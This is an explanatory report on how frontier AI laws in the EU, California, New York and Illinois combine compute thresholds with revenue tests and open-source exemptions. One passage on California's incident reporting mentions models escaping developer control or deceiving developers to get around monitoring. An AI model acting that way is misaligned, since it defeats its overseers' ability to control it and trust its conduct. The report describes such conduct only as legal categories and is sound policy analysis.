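# Revenue, firm size and open-source exemptions in frontier AI laws

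## Why lawmakers add a second test to a compute threshold

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Depending on the jurisdiction, a developer may have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, test its models or report serious incidents to the government. To decide which models and companies to cover, legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all started from the amount of computation used to train a model.

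A second test is any condition that a law adds to its compute threshold, whether it concerns revenue, spending, firm size or a model's licence. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the EU lightens duties for open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. Supporters and critics disagree about whether second tests protect small developers or leave dangerous models outside the law, and the answer depends largely on how a law combines the two tests.

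### Training compute as a legal proxy

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about ten thousand A100s running at that peak rate for a year.

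Current law uses two compute thresholds. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The higher threshold, 10^26, first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, and now defines a "frontier model" in the three state laws. It was aimed at future models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, put the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above 10^26 would have used more than twice as much compute as any of them, and its capabilities would have been unknown.

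Legislators want to limit risk, but compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. They use compute because it is much easier to work with. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its performance. A developer can estimate the compute from its budget before training starts, whereas it can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. Heim and Koessler add that the owner of a data centre can check the figure from outside, and that a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model.

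There is still disagreement about which compute should count toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent more compute. The EU Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The 1 percent figure is now out of date, because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning after the main run.

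A compute threshold was also attractive because it could spare smaller developers without a separate size exemption. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two Washington research centres held in 2023, observed that the most compute-intensive models then cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A rule aimed at those models would exempt smaller developers automatically, but only for as long as large training runs stayed expensive.

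### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of the chips for a training run follows from three numbers: the operations required, the useful operations a chip performs per second, and the price of an hour on that chip. Take 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40 percent of the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, and a rental price of $2 an hour:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
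- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours
- 69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 costs a tenth of that, about $14 million. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed experiments.

Nvidia's newer B200 chip performs roughly 9 × 10^14 useful operations per second at the same 40 percent of peak. The same 10^26 operations would then take about 31 million chip-hours and cost about $93 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour, though actual rental prices vary with the contract. A developer that can train in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed at some loss of numerical precision, would pay about $46 million. Crossing the same legal threshold therefore costs a third to two thirds less than on the older chip.

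As training runs get cheaper, more models exceed a compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. American export controls had this problem in the 1990s, when they defined a supercomputer by its speed. *Legal Considerations* recounts that ordinary commercial machines soon reached the limit, the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and the metric eventually became useless.

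Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers build more capable models with less compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes training after the main run, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

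A fixed compute threshold eventually covers cheap runs by small developers and misses efficient ones by leading laboratories. Changing the number cannot fix both problems, because a higher threshold spares more small developers but misses more of the efficient models, and a lower one does the reverse. This is the best reason for adding a second test. Lawmakers also have a political reason. An analysis of California's bill, written for the State Assembly, listed raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

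### Four kinds of threshold

After vetoing an earlier AI safety bill in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of scholars how the state should proceed. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares some quantity with a set value, and whoever exceeds it faces more scrutiny. The report sorts thresholds into four kinds by what they measure.

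Developer-level thresholds measure the company, for example by its revenue or number of employees. Federal workplace-safety rules, for instance, partially exempt businesses with ten or fewer workers from keeping injury logs. Cost-level thresholds measure what went into the model, such as training compute or training cost in dollars. Model-level thresholds measure the finished model, for example its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, much as consumer law limits the lead content of a toy. Impact-level thresholds measure the model's reach, most obviously by its number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act already singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

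A model's licence does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds of threshold. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers release models in very different ways, but they do not assign release to any kind of threshold. The model level is the closest match, because a licence attaches to a model and not to a company. But a licence governs who may use and alter the model, which has more to do with impact than with what the model can do.

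Drafters can mix different kinds of thresholds. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, listed company valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue and headcount alongside the 10^26 compute threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to pick the kind of threshold that matches their purpose. Revenue or headcount suits a law meant to encourage start-ups, while capability tests suit one meant to prevent misuse. (They have doubts about developer-level thresholds for AI in general, which a later section discusses.) They also ask when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run, but it learns its user numbers only after release, and may never learn them if anyone can download the model. A licence is public from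 the day of release, but the developer can change its mind until then. A duty that applies during training therefore cannot sensibly depend on user numbers, and can depend on a licence only if the law accepts a statement of intent.

### Three ways to combine two tests

A law can apply duties only to developers that meet both tests, or it can treat either test as enough. It can instead use the compute threshold to determine who is covered and the second test only to determine how heavy the duties are.

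California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, went through two of these designs in a few months. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a cost test, so that a newly trained model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations* points out that the performance test guarded against missing efficient models, while the cost test guarded against covering models that were cheap to train.

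The direction of the effect follows from logic, whatever the second test measures. Let T be the set of developers above the compute threshold and S the set that meets the second test.

- If both are required, the law covers T ∩ S, the developers in both sets. Every one of them is already in T, so coverage can shrink or stay the same but cannot grow.
- If either suffices, the law covers T ∪ S, the developers in at least one set. That includes all of T, so coverage can grow or stay the same but cannot shrink.
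- If the second test only sets the duties, the law covers T exactly, and the heavier duties fall on T ∩ S.

An exemption has the same effect as requiring a model to meet two tests. A law that covers models "above 10^26 operations, except open-weight models" applies only to models that exceed the threshold and have closed weights.

A cost test can leave a law's coverage unchanged at first and narrow it later. In 2024, any run above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, so SB 1047's cost test initially excluded nobody. On the arithmetic above, the H100 run at $139 million would meet both of the bill's tests, but the B200 run at $93 million would meet only the compute test. Better chips would therefore have taken a run with the same number of operations outside the law. The final bill let a state agency update the compute figure from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the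 $100 million.

Exceeding 10^25 operations is enough to bring a model under the EU's systemic-risk rule, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that line on other grounds, including its number of users. The three state laws use revenue to determine how heavy a company's duties are. Raising the revenue threshold therefore moves companies to lighter duties but doesn't exempt them.

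### Four invented developers

Four imaginary companies make the differences easier to follow. Developer A has $2 billion in annual revenue and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Developer B has used the same amount of compute but has only $50 million in annual revenue. Developer C has $2 billion in annual revenue, but trained its largest model with 5 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the American and European thresholds. Developer D has the same revenue and compute as B, but its model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. The other three keep their weights private.

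The table uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue test of $500 million. In the last column, an exemption for open weights replaces the revenue test.

| Developer | Compute alone | Both compute and revenue | Either compute or revenue | Revenue sets the duties | Compute, open weights exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rich, above the line | Covered | Covered | Covered | Heavier duties | Covered |
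| B: little revenue, above | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Lighter duties | Covered |
| C: rich, below | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | No duties | Not covered |
| D: little revenue, above, open weights | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |

Every design covers A, so arguments about second tests concern the other three. B has used as much compute as A, so if compute tracks danger at all, there is no reason to think B's model is safer. The difference is that B has less money to spend on compliance. C is covered only where revenue alone is enough, and such a rule treats a bank with a modest in-house chatbot the same as a laboratory that has found a very efficient way to train.

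D's treatment depends on which second test the legislature chose. Under a revenue test, D is treated the same as B despite its open weights. An exemption for open weights would cover D even if its revenue matched A's. The EU avoids this by withholding its open-source relief from systemic-risk models, so D could not rely on it there at 2 × 10^26 operations.

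## Revenue tests in the California, New York and Illinois laws

The California, New York and Illinois laws classify AI companies in almost the same words. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. In the earlier example, Developer A is large, and Developers B and D are smaller.

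California enacted this definition first, in September 2025, after its legislators had tried a cost test and then a compute threshold alone. New York's legislature passed a law with a cost test, then replaced that test with California's revenue test in 2026. Illinois also followed California's definition but added a heavier duty, an annual outside audit.

### How California arrived at $500 million

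SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024, used cost to set fines as well as for its $100 million coverage test. A developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage would have faced a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's compute cost, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For the $139 million training run in the earlier example, the maximum fines would have been about $14 million and $42 million.

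Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025. The text of July 8, 2025 had no test besides compute. It defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it gave all large developers the same duties. According to the bill's findings, no size test was needed because the compute threshold captured "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars".

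Even so, this draft protected smaller companies from later changes. From 2027 the attorney general could have redefined "large developer" by regulation, but only to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier. Regulating companies that had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier would have required a new statute. If the attorney general concluded that such companies might create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to send the legislature a report with a proposal.

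The revenue test appeared eight days later in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 16 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which records Wiener's agreement to add a condition of more than $100 million in annual gross revenue. The committee's staff justified the condition partly by citing the Governor's working group, which had called compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate, better suited to a first screening than a final decision. They also wanted to spare smaller start-ups an undue burden. They took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. The same amendments removed the finding that 10^26 operations captured only highly resourced developers.

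The first reason is weak because the working group criticised relying on compute alone but also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that warning to the committee in September. The second reason is stronger, because falling chip prices were already undermining the idea that only rich companies could reach 10^26 operations.

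In September Wiener and the committee raised the figure to $500 million as part of a package of concessions to opponents. According to the committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis dated September 11, the package also removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered. The staff did not explain why the figure should be $500 million rather than, for example, $250 million. They did explain the new two-tier structure, in which better-resourced developers would face stricter transparency duties, while every frontier developer would still have baseline duties on reporting and whistleblower protection.

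These amendments loosened the bill for some developers but tightened it for those with little revenue. Such developers had no duties under the July 16 version, which applied only to developers that met both a compute and a revenue threshold, but they had some under the September version. The table follows three companies that have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Annual revenue | Text of July 8, 2025 | After the July 16 amendments | Enacted law |
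|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million (Developer B) | Full duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| $2 billion (Developer A) | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The September changes affected company B, in the middle row, the most, taking it from no duties to a few. The September text also counted the revenue of affiliates, which the July wording had left out. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue and a parent company with $5 billion could have argued under the July version that it was too small, but it is a large frontier developer under the enacted law.

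### What California requires of each tier

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. As signed, it deals mainly with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

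The duties divide as follows.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | No duty | Write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework", and review it every year |
| Report when releasing a model | Seven basic facts | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework |
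| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state summaries of any risk assessments, by default every three months |
| Safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | No such claims about following the framework |
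| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging, and notice of employees' rights | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee |
| Civil penalty | None in the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework is the largest difference between the tiers. A large frontier developer must describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, how it responds to incidents and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. California lets each company set its own standard for these measures, but the company must publish that standard and is legally required to follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

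A smaller frontier developer publishes much less. Its report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most developers would put these facts in a product announcement. The list includes no test results or risk assessments, and the Act does not require a smaller developer to test its models or assess their risks.

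That omission weakens the other duties in the lower tier. The ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk doesn't affect a developer that never mentions the subject. Incident reporting has a similar weakness. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve harm that has already occurred: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth would give earlier warning. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer is unlikely to notice such deception unless it monitors its models, and only large frontier developers have to explain how they do that.

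The short report is due when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, copying or modification. If Developer B used its model only inside the company, it would not owe the report, but it would still have to report incidents. The Act has no exemption for open-weight models. Developer D would owe the report on the day it published its weights, because a public download lets other people copy and modify the model.

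### Which duties carry a fine

SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. It covers any "large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaches its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause does not make them liable if they fail to do so.

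Suppose Developers A and B each conceal a critical safety incident. Both have broken the law, but while the attorney general can sue A for up to $1 million, the Act provides no equivalent claim against B. The attorney general might be able to sue B under California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. SB 53 does not mention that law, and the attorney general would have to establish that it applies.

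The whistleblower provisions cover every frontier developer and give employees a more direct remedy. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, seek an injunction and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without it. An employee at B who told the attorney general about the concealed incident would have this protection, even though the concealment carries no fine.

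However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Smaller developers have no duty to assess such risks, so a start-up may employ nobody with that job. Staff without that job would have to rely on California's ordinary whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law in general.

New York and Illinois also reserve their main civil penalties for large frontier developers. In both states the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The baseline that California's committee described is therefore a legal duty in all three states, but smaller developers face little risk of a penalty for ignoring it.

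### New York's original test: money spent on compute

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes in March 2025, originally used compute spending to determine which developers it covered. The draft defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model. Its duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million in compute and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models.

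Distillation means using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The smaller model can come close to the larger one with a fraction of the compute, so it would usually fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations. New York's drafters therefore made distillation a separate criterion, which covered models distilled from a frontier model regardless of how much compute they used.

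The version of the RAISE Act that both houses passed (2025) instead used the $5 million figure as the minimum compute cost at which a distilled model counted as a frontier model. At the H100 price used in the earlier calculation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so a distilled model could have qualified with about one twenty-eighth of the compute that other models needed.

The clause would still have missed many small companies, because the $100 million total remained. Three cases show how the two conditions worked together:

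- A start-up distils another company's frontier model for $20 million. The result is a frontier model, but the start-up has spent only $20 million in total and owes nothing.
- A laboratory spends $139 million on a model above 10^26 operations and then distils it for $20 million. The laboratory is a large developer, and its duties apply to both models.
- A company distils six frontier models for $20 million each. Its total is $120 million, so it is a large developer although it never came near 10^26 operations.

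The distillation clause thus extended a large developer's duties to its smaller models. It did much less about a small company that cheaply copied a large developer's work, which is the case where a compute threshold works worst.

The passed version also required developers to price the final training run at the average published US cloud rates when training began, so a company could not report a lower cost because it owned its chips. Failed experiments and earlier runs did not count. The total had no time limit, so a developer that exceeded $100 million would have remained a large developer permanently. If a developer sold a frontier model outright and kept no rights in it, the buyer took over the duties.

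### New York's switch to revenue

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on the condition that the legislature amend it. According to the National Law Review, she negotiated the change from compute cost to revenue so that New York and California would use the same benchmark. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 and repeats California's definitions almost word for word. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that both thresholds are the same in the two states.

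The switch changed which companies carry the full duties. A laboratory with no revenue that had spent $300 million on frontier training runs was a large developer under the passed version but is a smaller one under the amended law. A retailer with $2 billion in revenue that trained a single model above 10^26 operations for $93 million is now a large frontier developer, although its model cost too little to count under the passed version.

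The same amendments removed distillation from the law. Under the amended definition, a model's training compute includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not expressly include the compute used to train a separate, larger model whose outputs served as training data. A distilled model is therefore a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. California's definition has the same wording. The amendments also removed the rule on outright sales, so a company that buys a frontier model without training one does not become a frontier developer.

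The duties became lighter. The passed version prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law dropped this prohibition and cut the fines to a tenth. But it added a lower tier, under which smaller frontier developers must publish the short report and report incidents. Under the passed version, a developer that had spent less than $100 million in total had no duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) concludes that neither state's law is scoped to apply to small developers, which is true of the heavier duties but not of the two reporting duties in the lower tier.

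New York requires smaller developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred, while California allows 15 days. But New York's amended law contains no whistleblower protections, so these developers' employees have only whatever protection other laws provide.

### Universities and registration in New York

New York also exempts some institutions regardless of size. The amended law does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share a large computing centre. The version passed before the amendments exempted colleges anywhere, but only from being classed as large developers, the only category that then had duties.

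A revenue test makes this exemption more important. A large research university can take in several billion dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and the definition of a large frontier developer counts gross revenue from any source. Without an exemption, a university that trained one model above 10^26 operations could have the same duties as a leading AI company, while a well-funded start-up with few customers would have lighter ones. This could happen in California, because SB 53 does not exempt universities. For now the problem is mostly hypothetical, since a training run that large would cost a university tens of millions of dollars.

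New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's name, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the frontier model is transferred. They also split the office's running costs.

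The office will publish a list of registered companies, which will show which developers accept that their revenue is above $500 million. Outsiders cannot otherwise easily check this for a private company that does not publish its accounts. A company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold will not appear on the list. Failing to register carries a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a business of this size, although the attorney general can seek the larger penalties if the company also fails to publish its framework or report an incident.

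New York's daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, but the law doesn't define that term. It defines only a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The sensible reading is a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer. The version of the Illinois bill that passed the state Senate contains the same phrase.

### Illinois and the annual audit

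Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with some obligations starting a year later. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the familiar thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, including affiliates. It divides most duties between the tiers as California's law does, but it adopts New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Large frontier developers must register every year and pay for the law's administration. Unlike New York's law, the text does not exempt universities.

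The Illinois law requires annual audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference from the California and New York laws. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it is complying, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. California's legislators had planned to require audits but removed them in September 2025, and New York's dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing it.

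The Illinois Senate text sets several conditions to keep the auditor independent. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to the unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

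The audit is fairly limited in scope. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as a check on compliance with the law's framework requirements. An auditor would examine whether a company had published a framework covering the required subjects and whether its internal controls worked. The law does not require the auditor to certify that a model is safe.

The revenue test makes more difference in Illinois than in the other two states because Illinois requires an audit only of larger frontier developers. In California, a company that crosses $500 million has to write documents and follow its own framework, and it risks a fine. In Illinois, it must also pay outsiders to inspect its work every year. The audit requirement strengthens the case for exempting companies that cannot afford one, but the exemption also means that a dangerous model from a smaller company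 would not be subject to the only independent check in any of the three laws.

### Who can change the thresholds

All three states set the $500 million threshold in statute, so changing it requires a new act of the legislature. California came closest to a more flexible system, but the September amendments replaced the attorney general's rulemaking power with advice from the Department of Technology. Each year, the department must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

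The California Legislature told the department that the first definition should cover models at the frontier of AI development, the second should cover developers at the frontier, and the third should cover "well-resourced frontier developers". The department must also consider how early a company can tell that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, much as the working group advised. A revenue test is simple and lets companies tell early whether they will be covered, but outsiders have more difficulty verifying the revenue of private companies.

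The department could recommend replacing revenue with another measure. In September the committee's staff expected that the department's proposals might include model capabilities as well as compute and money. But the department is instructed to find well-resourced developers, which implies that the upper tier should depend on resources. The July version of the bill required the attorney general to alert the legislature if poorer developers became dangerous. The enacted law gives nobody that specific duty and retains only a general finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant risks in the future and may then call for further legislation.

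New York's office will publish its first annual report, with any recommended changes to the law, in 2028. It can write rules to implement the law and may consider extra reporting requirements, but it has no express power to change the thresholds. Under the Illinois Senate text, the state's emergency management agency starts making recommendations by January 1, 2029. None of the three texts adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, the threshold would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the upper tier would slowly take in smaller companies unless legislators raised the threshold.

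Congress may also influence the figure. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft bill in the House of Representatives, also contains a $500 million revenue test. If Congress enacted a federal definition, California's department would have to align its recommendations with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. Any federal preemption would override the state law.

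## How the EU AI Act treats open-source models and small firms

The EU AI Act has no revenue test. Under its chapter on general-purpose AI models, a developer's duties depend on how capable the model is, which regulators judge mainly by training compute, and on whether the model is open source. Releasing a model as open source removes some paperwork for an ordinary general-purpose model but none for a systemic-risk model. The chapter gives small firms very few concessions, though they get others elsewhere in the Act.

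The chapter covers models far below the frontier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. That much compute costs about $139,000 at the H100 prices used earlier. A model that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, falls outside the chapter even if its training took more compute than that.

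The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Giving the model away or uploading it to a public repository also counts as putting it on the market. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, but it will base its enforcement on them.

### Which duties an open-source provider escapes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the amended text, lists four main duties:

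- Keep a technical file on how the provider trained and tested the model and how it performed, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, on request.
- Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
- Maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
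- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Under Article 54, providers based outside the EU have a fifth duty, to appoint a representative in the EU before they put a model on the market. An open-source provider is exempt from this duty and the first two unless its model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
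| Technical file | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for product builders | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training-content summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The Commission justifies this relief by saying that open models support research and economic growth, and that a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information has already made it fairly transparent. But publishing the weights reveals little about the training data, so the copyright and training-content duties remain.

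The transparency argument is convincing for product builders, who can read the published information and examine the model themselves. It is weaker for the technical file, because a developer can qualify for the exemption without publishing its test results or a description of its training process, leaving the AI Office without a ready-made file on either. The AI Office can still request information under its general powers, but it has to know what to ask for, and a foreign open-source provider is not required to have an EU representative who could receive the request.

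### What the Commission accepts as open source

A model qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and describe the architecture, the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build it into a product.

A developer may require users to credit it and anyone who passes the model on to keep the same terms. It may also ban uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. It can verify users' identities for security reasons but cannot unfairly turn people away, for example because of their country of origin.

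Three common kinds of restriction disqualify a licence:

- **Non-commercial or research-only clauses.** These deny businesses the right to use the model. They also undercut the economic reason for the relief, since companies cannot build products on a model that they may use only for research.
- **Limits on user numbers.** A clause that requires a new licence above a certain number of monthly users gives the right of use to small companies and withholds it from large ones. The developer can then refuse or charge a company whose product has become popular.
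- **Payment for access.** The Commission counts several indirect charges as payment, including compulsory support contracts, licences that are free for academics but not for businesses, and models available only on the developer's own paid or advertising-funded website. Collecting users' personal data also counts unless the developer uses the data only for security.

A developer can still earn money from an open-source model. The Commission allows developers to sell optional support and premium versions with extra features, as long as the model itself remains free. A company that publishes its weights could therefore sell access to a hosted copy, because anyone unwilling to pay could download the model instead.

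The Commission makes one concession for size in these conditions by disregarding payments between microenterprises, which the EU defines as firms with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets.

### How the Llama 4 and Kimi K2 licences compare

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 under a licence that lets most companies use and modify them for free. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Only a handful of companies are that large, but the Commission's guidelines list this kind of clause among the examples of restrictions that stop a licence from counting as open-source. Meta's acceptable use policy also withholds the licence for its multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies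 based there. On the Commission's reading, Llama 4 is open-weight but not open-source, so Meta cannot claim the Act's relief for open-source models.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified version of the MIT licence. The standard MIT licence easily meets the Commission's conditions because it requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Moonshot added a requirement that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the name "Kimi K2".

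Moonshot's condition is a harder case because it requires companies to credit the developer, which the Commission permits, but applies the requirement based on user numbers, which the Commission objects to. The licence probably qualifies, because a company that reaches the threshold only has to display a name and does not need Moonshot's permission or pay anything. However, the Commission could decide that a prominent label on a commercial product goes beyond ordinary attribution, since it is more demanding than a copyright notice in a file.

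Both companies released these models before August 2, 2025, when the chapter's duties began to apply. Providers of such older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### How the relief ends at 10^25 operations

Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The open-source exceptions in Articles 53 and 54 do not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

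The Commission expects a developer to estimate its training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and explain how it calculated the figure. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep checking as training proceeds. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold will therefore usually know that it cannot rely on the open-source relief long before it publishes any weights.

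The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30 percent. A developer could therefore make an acceptable estimate of 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, even if it used as many as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above it.

When a developer counts its training compute, it must include the compute it used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it discarded. But if it distils a larger model into a smaller one, it can leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A developer could therefore distil a systemic-risk model into a much cheaper open-source one and keep the relief. New York's legislators wrote a clause for this situation but later deleted it. In the EU, the Commission would have to designate the smaller model individually as a systemic-risk model.

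### Contesting the presumption

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue in its notification that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. It has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, forecasts based on smaller training runs, and details of the model's architecture and data. The Commission then decides whether this evidence clearly undermines the presumption, considering how far the model exceeds 10^25 operations.

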